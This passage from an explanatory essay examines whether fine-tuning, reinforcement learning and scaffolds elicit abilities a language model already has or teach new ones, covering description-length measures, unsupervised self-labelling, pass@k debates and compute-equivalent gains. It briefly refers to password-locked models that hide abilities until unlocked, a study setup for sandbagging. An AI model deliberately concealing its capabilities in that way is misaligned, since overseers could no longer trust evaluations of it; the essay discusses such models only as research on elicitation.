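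The figure depends on the training method. If Alice and Bob train too cautiously, the model's losses stay high for longer, and the same ability seems to need more information. Comparisons are therefore fair only when the method stays the same. The measure also doesn't count information in the questions, since Bob has them from the start. If the text of a question explained how to solve it, the measure would leave out the explanation, whereas a program of the kind Vergara-Browne and colleagues build has to contain the whole example.

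### Noise, a decisive example and a format

Donoway and colleagues use several simplified cases to show what affects the measure. In one, the "correct" answers are chosen at random. Suppose there are 100 questions with four options each. Each answer takes 2 bits to send, so Alice sends 200 bits. Bob's model may memorise all of these answers, but 100 new ones would still take 200 bits, so the measure is 200 − 200 = 0. Memorisation that doesn't help with new examples therefore adds nothing to the measure, however much training it took.

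In another case, the prompt doesn't make clear what kind of answer the user wants. The question "What is 2 + 2?" might call for "4", "A simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". If a model can already give all of these, a single example is enough to indicate the right one. Donoway and colleagues think this is why one demonstration can be enough for elicitation.

They also argue that one example can remove more uncertainty about the rule than its answer contains, but their assumptions rule this out. They assume that only one rule fits the example and that the rules are spread evenly over the possible answers, so there must be as many answers as rules. With eight of each, the answer takes three bits to send and removes three bits of uncertainty. A surprising answer can remove more uncertainty than a typical one. If seven of eight rules predict "no" and the answer is "yes", that "yes" removes three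 bits, but it also takes three bits to send. On average, a yes-or-no answer cannot remove more than one bit. Elicitation needs little information because the model has few candidates to choose from.

When a model learns a test's answer format, the quick drop in loss can hide how slowly it learns the task itself. If answers must begin "The answer is", even a model that can't do the task will learn those words within a few examples. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the loss on the answer itself, or teaching the format separately beforehand.

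Another case gives a way to recognise teaching. Suppose a task involves 100 separate concepts and each training example covers one of them, chosen at random. Early on, the model knows so few concepts that it does badly on most new questions. As it learns more of them, the information it absorbs per example rises, peaking at around 179 examples. After that, most examples repeat concepts the model already knows, so it absorbs less from each one. In elicitation, by contrast, the information absorbed per example should fall from the start, because the first examples bring out most of the capability.

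The 2026 paper *Bits That Count* reports that real models show these two patterns on tasks that include arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. It finds that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less information than teaching for comparable performance, in many cases only a few bits from one example. Donoway and colleagues preview an experiment in which they first taught a model a skill such as multiplication in another notation. The information needed for the target task then fell by a factor of about 10 to 100, and the pattern changed from teaching to elicitation. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers taught the skill themselves and so knew which models had it.

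A rising curve is therefore good evidence of teaching, but a falling curve is weaker evidence of elicitation, because teaching can also produce one. If the model lacks a single concept, the first example supplies it and every later example repeats it, so the curve falls from the start.

The average can also hide an important gain on a rare subject. If a model learns a rule that saves 5 bits per question on 1% of the test questions, the average saving across the whole test is only 0.05 bits per question.

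### How few weights need to change

Fine-tuning normally adjusts millions or billions of weights, so it is hard to tell how much information it adds. The 2025 paper *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limits that amount by training only a small number of randomly chosen weights. Training 10 to 100 weights closed up to 50% of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands.

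Limiting the number of weights that fine-tuning can change also limits how much information it can add. If each weight has 16 bits, ten weights can hold at most 160 bits, however many examples they were trained on. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025) estimates that language models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight. At that rate, 100 weights hold about 200 bits of facts, and a model with 7 billion weights holds about 14 billion bits. Almost all the information the model needed to close half the gap must therefore have come from the weights that didn't change.

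But 160 bits can still hold four ten-digit combinations. The result rules out that fine-tuning wrote a large body of mathematics into ten weights, but it may still have written in something small and essential. Ordinary fine-tuning benchmarks also don't require much new material. *Sparsity May Be All You Need* (Rios and Dognin, 2025) proposes training a small random share of the weights as a simple alternative to standard methods, but its success on such tasks doesn't show that every task needs so little.

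Training that only deletes weights still adds information, through the choice of which weights to delete. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Reasoning and Adaptation* reports that setting fewer than 0.05% of a model's weights to zero can match full fine-tuning. Specifying 0.05% of a billion weights takes about 6 million bits, or nearly 800 kilobytes, if every selection is equally likely. That is far more than the 545 bytes that raised Olmo3 to 72.2%.

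Counting weights can also leave out information that researchers used earlier and that a fair count would include. A post on the forum LessWrong, *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, reports that changing a single number, using only about four German tokens, destroyed a small model's ability to predict German text. The post describes this as "cheating" in a sense, because German text had already been used to find the component that the number controls.

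### Labels from the model itself

Another approach is to fine-tune a model without giving it any correct answers. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) have the model label its own training examples. The tasks involve judging claims, such as that a solution to a school mathematics problem is correct or that one reply is more helpful than another.

The method searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. For example, two of the claims might be "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests". If the first is labeled true, the model will predict that the second is true as well, because both fit its concept of harmlessness. Labeling one true and the other false would make the labels harder to predict from each other.

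Predictability alone has a trivial solution, which is to give every claim the same label. Wen and colleagues therefore add a simple rule of consistency, for example that two different answers to the same problem can't both be correct. The search then works as follows:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the others.
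3. Repair any contradictions that this creates.
4. Keep the change if the whole set scores better. Sometimes keep it even if the set scores worse, but do so less and less often as the search goes on.
5. Repeat, returning to earlier examples so that the model can correct its mistakes.

Finally, they fine-tuned the model on the labels it had produced. They used Llama 3 base models and compared the result with fine-tuning on labels from other sources. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

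| Task | Benchmark or human labels | Labels from GPT-4o | The model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking GSM8K solutions | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| Checking answers to questions with common misconceptions | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5 | 77.0 | 79.7 |

Without labels, a carefully designed prompt often did no better than guessing on the first three tasks. On the fourth, the people Wen and colleagues recruited were right only 60% of the time, so the model is very unlikely to have learnt the skill from them.

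Alice no longer has to send Bob any answers. He has the questions and the same model, so he can run the same search and produce the labels himself. This is much stronger evidence of elicitation than a small number of examples, which could still contain the one fact the model lacks.

A task designed to be impossible supports this reading. Wen and colleagues asked a model to judge which of two poems was better, but secretly counted a poem as better if it mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, since it can find only distinctions that the model already makes.

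People still choose the questions, word the task and state the rule of consistency. For the GSM8K task, they also supply candidate solutions written by language models. In the task of choosing the better reply, the search without the consistency rule almost always gave every example the same label. These contributions contain few bits about which answers are right, but they specify what kind of distinction the model should look for. Wen and colleagues also couldn't check whether Llama's pretraining text included some of the benchmark answers. If it did, the model would be recalling answers it had memorised, but the fine-tuning still wouldn't have taught them.

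The experiment nearly establishes that nobody taught the model the answers, but it leaves open whether the model could already make the judgements before the search. The search compares each example with many others and repeatedly revises earlier labels, so it may reach conclusions that the model could not have reached about any one example alone. The tasks also test only whether the model can judge solutions, not whether it can produce them.

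### Pointing to an ability or completing it

A few bits can tell a model which of its abilities to use, or they can be the last piece of an ability it doesn't have. Subtracting complexities worked for Maisy's safe because the combination was the whole task, but it works less well when the combination is only part of the task. Suppose opening a vault takes years of knowledge about locks and alarms, as well as a ten-digit code. An expert who lacks only the code, which is 33 bits, has nearly all the information she needs but still can't open the vault. Another expert may know the code but not realise that anyone wants the vault open. One sentence would be enough to get either of them to open it, but only the first would learn how to get in.

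Teaching a model arbitrary facts can take very little information. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) taught a version of Llama 3.1 the official identifiers of 800 medical terms, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia, a loss of coordination. The catalogue has 18,961 entries, so picking out one identifier takes about 14 bits, and all 800 take about 11,000 bits, or 1.4 kilobytes. That is the same order of magnitude as the programs that raised Olmo3's scores in mathematics and translation. Yet the model knew only 2.8% of the identifiers beforehand, so nearly all of this was teaching rather than elicitation.

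The program of 4,358 bits helped Olmo3 solve problems that weren't in the program, whereas identifiers help only with the terms they belong to. When Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi taught the model 400 pairs from another catalogue, it picked up only 5.8% of the pairs they had held back. As with the password-locked models, broad improvement on new problems is the better sign of elicitation.

Sampling a model before fine-tuning can sometimes show whether it already held the information it seems to gain. Before training, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi asked the model for each identifier 50 times, with some randomness, and counted a fact as latent if at least one answer was correct. Blind guessing would almost never hit the right entry among thousands, so even one correct answer suggests that the weights held some trace of the fact. The model took an average of 2.9 passes through the training data to learn the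 latent facts, and 11.4 to learn the others. Training mostly strengthened existing links for the latent facts and probably had to create them for the others, although 50 wrong answers can't prove that the model held no trace of a fact.

For someone worried about misuse, how much information must be added to a model may matter more than whether the model already has the capability. If a dangerous task takes a lot of information to perform from scratch but only a few kilobytes with the model, the model supplies most of the information needed. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest measuring the risk of releasing a model's weights in this way. The risk also depends on how easily someone could find those kilobytes, which their length doesn't measure, since a secret can be the same length as a page from a public manual.

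### Short programs that take a long time

"Try every number in order" is a very short instruction that will open any safe with a numerical combination, although it contains none of the digits. A program's length doesn't include its running time, so by this measure Maisy needs only one more sentence of instruction to open every such safe, even if the dialling would take her centuries.

Computation can also build an ability that nobody would call latent. DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, started from random weights and the rules of chess. It learnt to play far better than any person by playing against itself, which took an enormous amount of computation. The rules and the training program take up little space, so expert chess has low complexity conditional on the untrained network, even though that network could not play chess.

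Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the final program, not the search that produced it. Donoway and colleagues see it as an advantage that their measure works for any amount of computation, which is reasonable for measuring information. But judging whether a model already had an ability also requires knowing how much computation the program needs. A 500-byte prompt that works on the next reply is strong evidence that the ability was nearly ready for use, while a 500-byte program that needs a month of training is much weaker evidence.

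Most of the fine-tuning experiments here use little computation compared with pretraining, so this objection has limited force. It matters more when a model generates its own training material and learns from it over many rounds. Donoway and colleagues define excess description length for training on given answers, and they say that extending it to reinforcement learning will take further work.

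## Whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning ability

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for right answers that it finds itself, without giving it worked solutions to learn from. If the model then becomes much better at mathematics, it may already have had the ability, or the training may have added it. Training did add ability to AlphaZero, which learnt chess in much the same way, starting from a network that could not play. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether language models are like AlphaZero, and much of the disagreement is over how to interpret what a model can do when given hundreds of attempts.

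### Rewards and repeated attempts

The usual method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It needs problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with numerical answers or programming tasks with tests. The model writes a group of solutions to the same problem, and the program gives each one a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In GRPO, the most common version, the training procedure then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

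advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight solutions are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right solution gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The procedure makes the tokens of the right solutions more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. Every token in a solution gets the same advantage, so bad steps are also reinforced if the solution happens to reach the right answer.

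Researchers usually report pass@1, which is how often a single attempt is right. To measure the limits of what a model can do, they use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A problem that the model has a 1% chance of solving per attempt therefore adds almost nothing to pass@1, but has a 92% chance of counting as solved in pass@256.

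### Base models catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used pass@k to compare base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning. The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. The six benchmarks ranged from GSM8K to AIME, a difficult American school competition. Both versions of each model got the same prompt, without solved examples.

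The models trained with reinforcement learning did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. Results were similar on programming tasks and on mathematics problems with pictures, although the starting models there had already had some post-training.

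Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on part of Omni-MATH, a set of competition problems, and tested it as training went on. The figures are percentages.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
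| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

After reinforcement learning, the model solved four times as many training problems on the first attempt as it had before, but fewer when given 256 attempts at each. On AIME 2024, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of which the base version had also solved.

To check whether the trained model's solutions were also new, Yue and colleagues measured their perplexity, or how hard they were for the base model to predict. The solutions were as easy to predict as the more predictable of the base model's own. This is weak evidence by itself that they weren't new, because Yue and colleagues tested only two problems.

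Yue and colleagues also tested a Qwen model trained by distillation, meaning that it had learnt from solutions written by a much stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. It scored clearly higher than its base model at every k, so pass@k can detect an expansion in reasoning ability. They concluded that distillation can add new patterns of reasoning, whereas the abilities that current reinforcement learning brings out come from the base model and are limited by it.

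Their own results contain exceptions. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the models trained with each of the six algorithms they compared solved slightly more problems than the base model when given 256 attempts (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). Such small differences are weak evidence of a new ability, but they show that training need not reduce the number of problems a model can solve. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the losses to problems that the base model solves only rarely. On these problems, training can remove the few correct approaches that the base model would have found over many attempts.

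### Lucky answers

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone guessing at random would have a 0.1% chance of being right on each attempt, and so would solve about 23% of the problems in 256 attempts and about 64% in 1,024, the number Yue and colleagues allowed for AIME 2024. Models don't guess uniformly, and their guesses may be much better. If partial reasoning narrows an answer to 50 equally likely candidates, 256 guesses will include the right one 99% of the time.

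Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) make a general form of this objection in *Beyond Pass@k*. Any model that gives the right answer any nonzero probability will reach a pass@k of 100% if k is large enough. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values, and it solved every one within 8,192 attempts.

Some researchers prefer to report the share of problems that a model solves at least a set fraction of the time. Suppose one model solves every problem half the time, and another solves half of the problems every time. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. Given ten attempts per problem, the first solves 99.9% of the problems at least once, and the second still solves 50%. If only problems solved at least 80% of the time count, the first scores zero and the second 50%. On problems unlike those in training, GRPO raised the share that Qwen solved at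 least 80% of the time from 1.1% to 12.0%. The share it solved at least 20% of the time rose only from 14.9% to 22.7%.

So training made the model more reliable, which Yue and colleagues don't deny. Harding and Sharadin's definition of a capability also requires reliability, but only under at least one combination of prompt and sampling method, and these tests used just one combination. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time under an ordinary prompt might solve it 90% of the time under a better one. The 2% success rate would then be a sign of a latent ability, unless those successes were luck.

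Reading a model's correct solutions can show whether it reasoned or guessed. Yue and colleagues read all the correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems, those that a model got right less than 5% of the time. The base model solved 25 of these problems, 24 of them with valid reasoning in at least one solution. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the model could sometimes answer without showing any working. The base model solved seven of the hardest remaining problems, and five of the six they could judge had a valid solution. Programming tasks gave the same overall pattern, and a program that passes every test is very unlikely to be a guess. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) also reports a manual check in which valid reasoning supported most correct answers.

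Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reached a different result with a larger sample. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning, and counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. There were too many solutions for people to read, so another model judged the reasoning in each one several times. The base model caught up when they checked only answers, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts when they also checked the reasoning.

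AIME 2025 is the better test of the two because it came out after the base model's training data ended. The advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and there was none on Minerva. Wen, Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because Minerva has many physics problems and free-form answers, while the model had trained on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The judge can make mistakes, and they checked its judgments by hand on only some of the hardest problems. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so a difference of 10 percentage points is three problems.

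Wen, Liu and colleagues explain how rewarding only answers can improve reasoning. They assume that valid reasoning leads to a right answer more often than invalid reasoning does. If the rates are 90% and 20%, for example, valid reasoning will be more common among the rewarded solutions in a group than among the others, so training makes it more likely on average. The explanation fails where a model has a bad habit that happens to give right answers, because training will strengthen that habit too. It also requires the group to include both rewarded and unrewarded solutions.

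### More steps and more attempts

Yue and colleagues trained for a few hundred steps, which may have been too few for anything new to appear. ProRL, a method from Nvidia, trains for thousands of steps on several kinds of task. The 2025 paper that introduced it claims that the method expands what a model can solve. According to Wen, Liu and colleagues, the paper reports new patterns of reasoning but also some loss in pass@k.

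*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that ProRL's gains level off after about 3,000 training steps. After the 1.5-billion-weight model had stopped improving, its average mathematics score began to rise again when it wrote 512 solutions to each problem in training instead of 16. Further training with 16 solutions lowered the score.

They have a theoretical reason for this. When training raises the probability of the correct solutions in a group, it lowers the probability of other solutions, some of which may be correct ones that the model didn't happen to write this time. An approach that the model takes 1% of the time is missing from 85% of groups of 16, but from only 0.6% of groups of 512. In a simulation where many different choices counted as correct, small groups caused some of them to lose probability, and very large groups prevented this. The losses that Yue and colleagues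 measured may therefore come partly from small groups. When they increased the group size from 8 to 32, pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) describes a model for advanced science problems that was trained in a long stage, followed by one with larger groups.

A rising average score could come from either preserving what a base model can do or adding to it. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) provides the clearest evidence of new ability. It uses invented families of programming problems, chosen because the pretrained model failed to solve them even in many attempts. During reinforcement learning, the reward stayed near zero for a long time and then climbed abruptly until the model solved almost every problem.

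Even here, the model may have succeeded occasionally before training. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt fails 256 times in a row about 8% of the time, and a model with a one in 10,000 chance nearly always fails all 256. But training involves far more attempts than a test does. Over 160,000 attempts, a model with a one in 10,000 chance would succeed about 16 times, enough for training to begin reinforcing those successes. If that happened, training raised the model's success rate from a level that no practical test would detect to near-perfect accuracy, and it would be strange to say the model already had the ability.

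### When every attempt fails

If all eight solutions to a problem are wrong, every reward is 0, so the group average and every advantage are also 0. The problem then has no effect on the weights, except through any training terms that don't depend on reward. The same happens when all eight are right. A group whose solutions all get the same reward is called a zero-advantage group. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) still lists such groups as one of the method's two basic limitations. With groups of eight, a problem that the model solves 1% of the time produces no right solution in 92% of groups. Zero-advantage groups also stopped reinforcement learning from unlocking the password-locked models that imitated random text.

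Standard training therefore learns mostly from problems that the model can already solve some of the time. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get round this with a small amount of help from a stronger model, the teacher. They repeated the following round three times:

1. Have the model attempt each training problem up to 256 times, and record when it first succeeds.
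2. Choose ten problems that it solves only after more than 32 attempts, and ten that it doesn't solve in 256.
3. Fine-tune the model on the teacher's solutions to these 20 problems.
4. Choose a range of problems hard enough to be useful but with enough successes to learn from, and run ordinary GRPO on it.

They did this with five models of 7 or 8 billion weights and tested them on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, whereas reinforcement learning without the help lowered it by 0.5. The starting models had failed all 256 attempts on 538 problems, counting each model separately. After training, the models solved 226 of these but failed every attempt on 38 problems they had solved before, so the number of unsolved problems fell to 350.

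Some of the starting scores look too low. Cai and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B solved none of the AIME 2024 problems at the first attempt and 23.3% in 256 attempts. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that the base version of Qwen3-8B solved about 20% at the first attempt, and 68.3% of a larger set of AIME problems in 256 attempts. Another of the five models also solved none at the first attempt, yet Wen, Liu and colleagues trusted it to judge solutions to AIME problems. A testing condition, such as a short limit on answer length, may have lowered these scores. If so, part of the 9.8 points might come from learning to give an answer under that condition.

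If the gain is real, it is hard to say whether the teacher's solutions taught the model a new ability or elicited one it already had. Sixty solutions are few, and the improvement on problems they don't cover suggests elicitation, as it did for the password-locked models. The teacher was also prompted to use general habits, such as trying several approaches, reflecting on its work and checking that the work is coherent. Base models already do these things sometimes, so the solutions may mainly have made the model do them more often.

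But the model had failed half of the problems 256 times each, and the teacher's solutions to these may contain methods it didn't know, possibly many across sixty solutions. The model would then practise the new methods on other problems during reinforcement learning until they became reliable, which would look like broad improvement even though the teacher had supplied the essential part. Replacing the teacher's solutions with the model's own rare successes on the ten solvable problems would help to show whether the gain depended on the teacher's knowledge. If this worked equally well, the gain didn't require that knowledge. Comparing the teacher-based method with ordinary reinforcement learning can't show this, because the two also trained on different selections of problems.

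### Borrowing the trained model's words

Zhang and colleagues examined individual solutions to find the source of the gain. They removed duplicates of the 2022 and 2023 AIME problems from the training set, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, and tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Pass@1 rose from 10.00% to 19.32%. They then tried to reproduce this rise by changing how the base model produces text, without changing its weights.

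One experiment ran the base model and the trained model on the same text. Wherever their most probable next tokens differed, which was at about 4% of positions, the procedure used the trained model's token. Everywhere else, it sampled from the base model. This mixed procedure scored 18.44%, which is 90.5% of the way from the base model's score to the trained model's. Its solutions were nearly twice as long as the base model's and almost as long as the trained model's, because each token from the trained model affects everything the base model writes after it.

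The trained model nearly always began its solutions with "Alright", and the base model seldom did. When Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to start with that one word and then left it alone, it scored 13.23%, or 35% of the gain. The table compares this with some of their other results:

| What the base model did | pass@1 on 120 AIME problems (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 10.00 |
| Began with "Alright" | 13.23 |
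| Began with "Alright, I" | 11.61 |
| Began with "Alright" and used its own most probable token wherever the models disagreed | 14.74 |
| Wrote "Wait" at positions chosen by a fixed rule | 4.48 |
| Used the trained model's token wherever the models disagreed | 18.44 |
| (The trained model by itself) | 19.32 |

Like "Let's think step by step", "Alright" contains no mathematics and is the same for every problem, so any ability it brings out must come from the base model's weights. Perhaps Qwen's pretraining text included many careful solutions that began this way, and the word leads the model to imitate them. But the 35% figure is less certain than this argument, because adding ", I" halved the gain for no obvious reason, and the base model's score varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% across runs.

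The borrowed 4% of tokens is much weaker evidence that the ability was already there. In a solution of 6,217 tokens, 4% is about 250 tokens. If each carried one bit of information about how to proceed, together they would carry 250 bits, and specifying an AIME answer takes only about ten. The trained model also reads everything written so far before it supplies a token, so it could steer the base model through a solution that the base model would never have found. The base model's own choices at the same positions recovered little of this gain, so it matters which tokens the trained model picks. Zhang and colleagues accept that their experiment doesn't show whether reinforcement learning creates new ways of reasoning.

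In 38 successful solutions to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, about three-quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording. Under 3% were openings or words such as "Wait" that often introduce a check. The trained model wrote "Wait" nearly six times per solution, and the base model hardly ever did. But forcing the base model to write it by rule lowered its score, presumably because the rule often interrupted reasoning that was going well.

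Venhoff and colleagues (2025), whose work Zhang and colleagues discuss, found that base models already have behaviours such as backtracking and checking, and that models trained to reason mainly learn when to use them. If timing matters so much, we would expect the fixed rules to fail, as they did. But training could still add ability. Someone who can carry out every medical test but doesn't know when to order one isn't yet a competent doctor. Similarly, if a model can check a calculation when someone points to it, but has to learn in training which calculations need checking, then it had only part of the ability beforehand.

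### Sharpening the base model

If training only makes a base model favour solutions that it already finds likely, a better sampling method should do the same without training. Karan and Du (2025) tested this with power sampling, which raises the probability of every complete solution to a power, such as 4, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. If the only two possible solutions had probabilities of 60% and 40%, these would become about 84% and 16%. A model can write too many solutions to list, so the method approximates this by repeatedly rewriting parts of a draft and usually keeping the more probable version. According to Zhang and colleagues, Karan and Du reported results close to those of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on MATH500.

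Zhang and colleagues found a smaller effect. Power sampling raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on MATH500 from 71.1% to 73.5%, whereas the trained model scored 84.4%. Power sampling gave no consistent gain on AIME. It helped on the 2025 test, but only as much as greedy decoding did, and it did slightly worse than ordinary sampling on the 2024 test.

The two-solution example suggests why. Sharpening helps when the more probable solution is right and hurts when it is wrong. Most of what the base model writes on AIME is wrong, so making it more confident helps little. The test also had practical problems. Zhang and colleagues limited answers to 8,192 tokens, and power sampling raised the share of AIME solutions that ended without an answer from 12.2% to 22.4%. More solutions also got stuck repeating themselves. Power sampling might do better with a longer limit or a better approximation, but the result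 does rule out this version of sharpening as the explanation for the gain from training on hard problems.

### What a base model's distribution contains

Yue and colleagues say that the trained model's solutions are already in the base model's distribution. In the weakest sense, this means only that the base model gives them a probability above zero, as would a model that picks its words at random. Low perplexity is a stricter condition but still a weak one. If a base model gives each token of a 1,000-token solution a probability of about 83% on average, which is a perplexity of 1.2, the whole solution has a probability of about one in 10^79. Any particular long text is improbable in this way, so the relevant quantity is the total probability of all the correct solutions, which perplexity doesn't measure.

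Pass@k measures reasoning ability up to a point. If a base model solves a problem with valid reasoning a few times in 256 attempts, it is fair to say that the model can find a solution within that budget. But pass@k doesn't require the model to identify which of its solutions is correct. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 36.7% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, while its most frequent answer was correct for only 16.7%. A user without the answers would often not know which solution to believe. Reinforcement learning supplies some of that judgement by rewarding correct solutions.

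A model could in principle learn a lot from those rewards. The run by Yue and colleagues had 450 training steps, each with 128 problems and eight solutions per problem, for a total of 460,800 rewards. Each reward is either 0 or 1 and carries at most one bit, so together they carry at most about 58 kilobytes. That is roughly a hundred times the size of the program that raised Olmo3 to 72.2% on GSM8K. The model surely absorbed far less, but the amount of information in the rewards can't by itself show that training only elicited abilities the model already had.

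A solution can also be new even if none of its steps are. Suppose a problem needs three insights, and the base model has each of them 5% of the time, independently of the others. It will have all three in about one of every 8,000 attempts, so the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds is only about 3%. If training on easier problems raises the chance of each insight to 80%, the model will solve the hard problem about half the time. Training would have strengthened only things the model could already do, but the model could now solve a problem that had been out of reach in practice. The claim that a trained model can't exceed its base model may therefore hold for individual steps but not for whole solutions.

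The comparison at large k also doesn't measure everything that training adds. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the base model solved 61.6% of problems within 256 attempts and the trained model solved 61.4%. The mixed procedure, which takes only some of its tokens from the trained model, solved 67.5%. Its lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model might be due to chance. The trained model's approaches to problems had become less varied, which seems to have hidden some of the value of its choices. When the researchers instead picked one of the two models at random for each complete solution, favouring the trained one, the result was no better than the trained model alone.

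### From small models to large ones

Wen, Liu and colleagues note that most of these studies use models with no more than 32 billion weights, because the training is expensive. Several of the experiments here used models with 1.5 to 8 billion. The experiments mostly use mathematics problems that a model answers in a single response of limited length. The largest developers can train for much longer, on more kinds of task, and have models use tools and respond to the results. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods, and suggest that larger-scale training and interaction over many turns might let models exceed the base model's abilities.

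There are reasons to expect a difference at larger scale, in either direction. A stronger base model solves more hard problems at least occasionally, so fewer groups consist entirely of failures and reinforcement learning has more successes to reinforce. Longer training also gives a model more chances to combine steps it has learnt separately. On the other hand, a stronger base model has learnt more in pretraining, so a word like "Alright" can bring out more. Outsiders can rarely run the comparison, because developers of the largest commercial models usually don't release the base versions.

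Some of the results may not carry over even to other small models. Zhang and colleagues repeated the token-borrowing experiment on two more pairs of base and trained models, where borrowing tokens recovered 88.6% and 86.5% of the gain on MATH500. But they tested the effect of "Alright" only on Qwen3-4B-Base, and a model with different pretraining text might respond to a different word or to none.

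## Scaffolds, tools and the gains found after training

Unlike reinforcement learning, a scaffold changes the software around a model without changing its weights. Engineers can sometimes use one to raise a model's scores a great deal, months after its release. It is hard to tell whether the model already had the ability behind such a gain, because the engineers have often also given it new tools and information.

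### What happens in the loop

Suppose a user asks a system to find out why a web server won't start. The scaffold sends the model a prompt that describes the task, lists the tools and explains how to request one. The model writes a short plan and a command to display the server's error log. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the text so far and sends it all back to the model. The log shows that another program is using the network port the server needs, so the model writes one command to stop that program and another to restart the server. If the restart fails, the scaffold adds the error message to the text, and the model tries something else. The loop ends when the model reports that it has finished or when it reaches a limit on time, tokens or money.

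The model produces only text throughout. The tools supply things that fixed weights lack:

- A calculator or a program that runs code gives exact arithmetic.
- A web browser gives current facts, including those that changed after training ended.
- Files give memory, since the model can save notes in one run and read them in another.
- A command line or a laboratory robot gives the power to act.

Giving a model a tool doesn't guarantee a gain. Toolformer, a small model trained to use several tools, became much better at arithmetic and factual questions but hardly any better at translation, although one of its tools was a translator.

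A human technician would also have to read the log, and needing to do so wouldn't mean that she couldn't repair servers. But if her instructions had named the program to stop, her success would be much weaker evidence of her skill. Scaffolds range between these extremes, from little more than the loop and a command line to detailed advice from people who have studied the task.

### Gains measured in training compute

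*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews the methods known when GPT-4 was still new. It calls these methods post-training enhancements and sorts them into five overlapping kinds: tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several solutions, and better data for fine-tuning.

Five points on a mathematics test may be worth more or less than five points on a reading test. To compare enhancements, Davidson and colleagues asked how much more computation the developer would have had to spend on training to get the same improvement. If a model trained with compute C reaches some score with the enhancement, and a model without it needs compute C′ to reach that score, then

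compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

In one clear example, a team fine-tuned a copy of GPT-3 to estimate whether a solution to a GSM8K problem was correct. For each new problem, the original model wrote 100 solutions, and the system submitted the one this verifier rated highest. A GPT-3 model with under 7 billion weights did better with the verifier than a model with 175 billion weights did with ordinary fine-tuning. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the verifier improved performance by as much as a more than 26-fold increase in training compute would have. Training the verifier took about 0.05% of the original training compute, but producing each answer took about 200 times as much compute as before.

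When there was no larger model to compare against directly, they estimated the gain from a trend. For instance, in one study a better way of training verifiers raised a score by 8 percentage points, while 200 times as much training compute raised it by 20 points. If multiplying compute by a given factor always adds the same number of points, a gain of 8 points is equivalent to using 200^(8/20), or about 8, times as much compute.

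The table gives one example of each kind.

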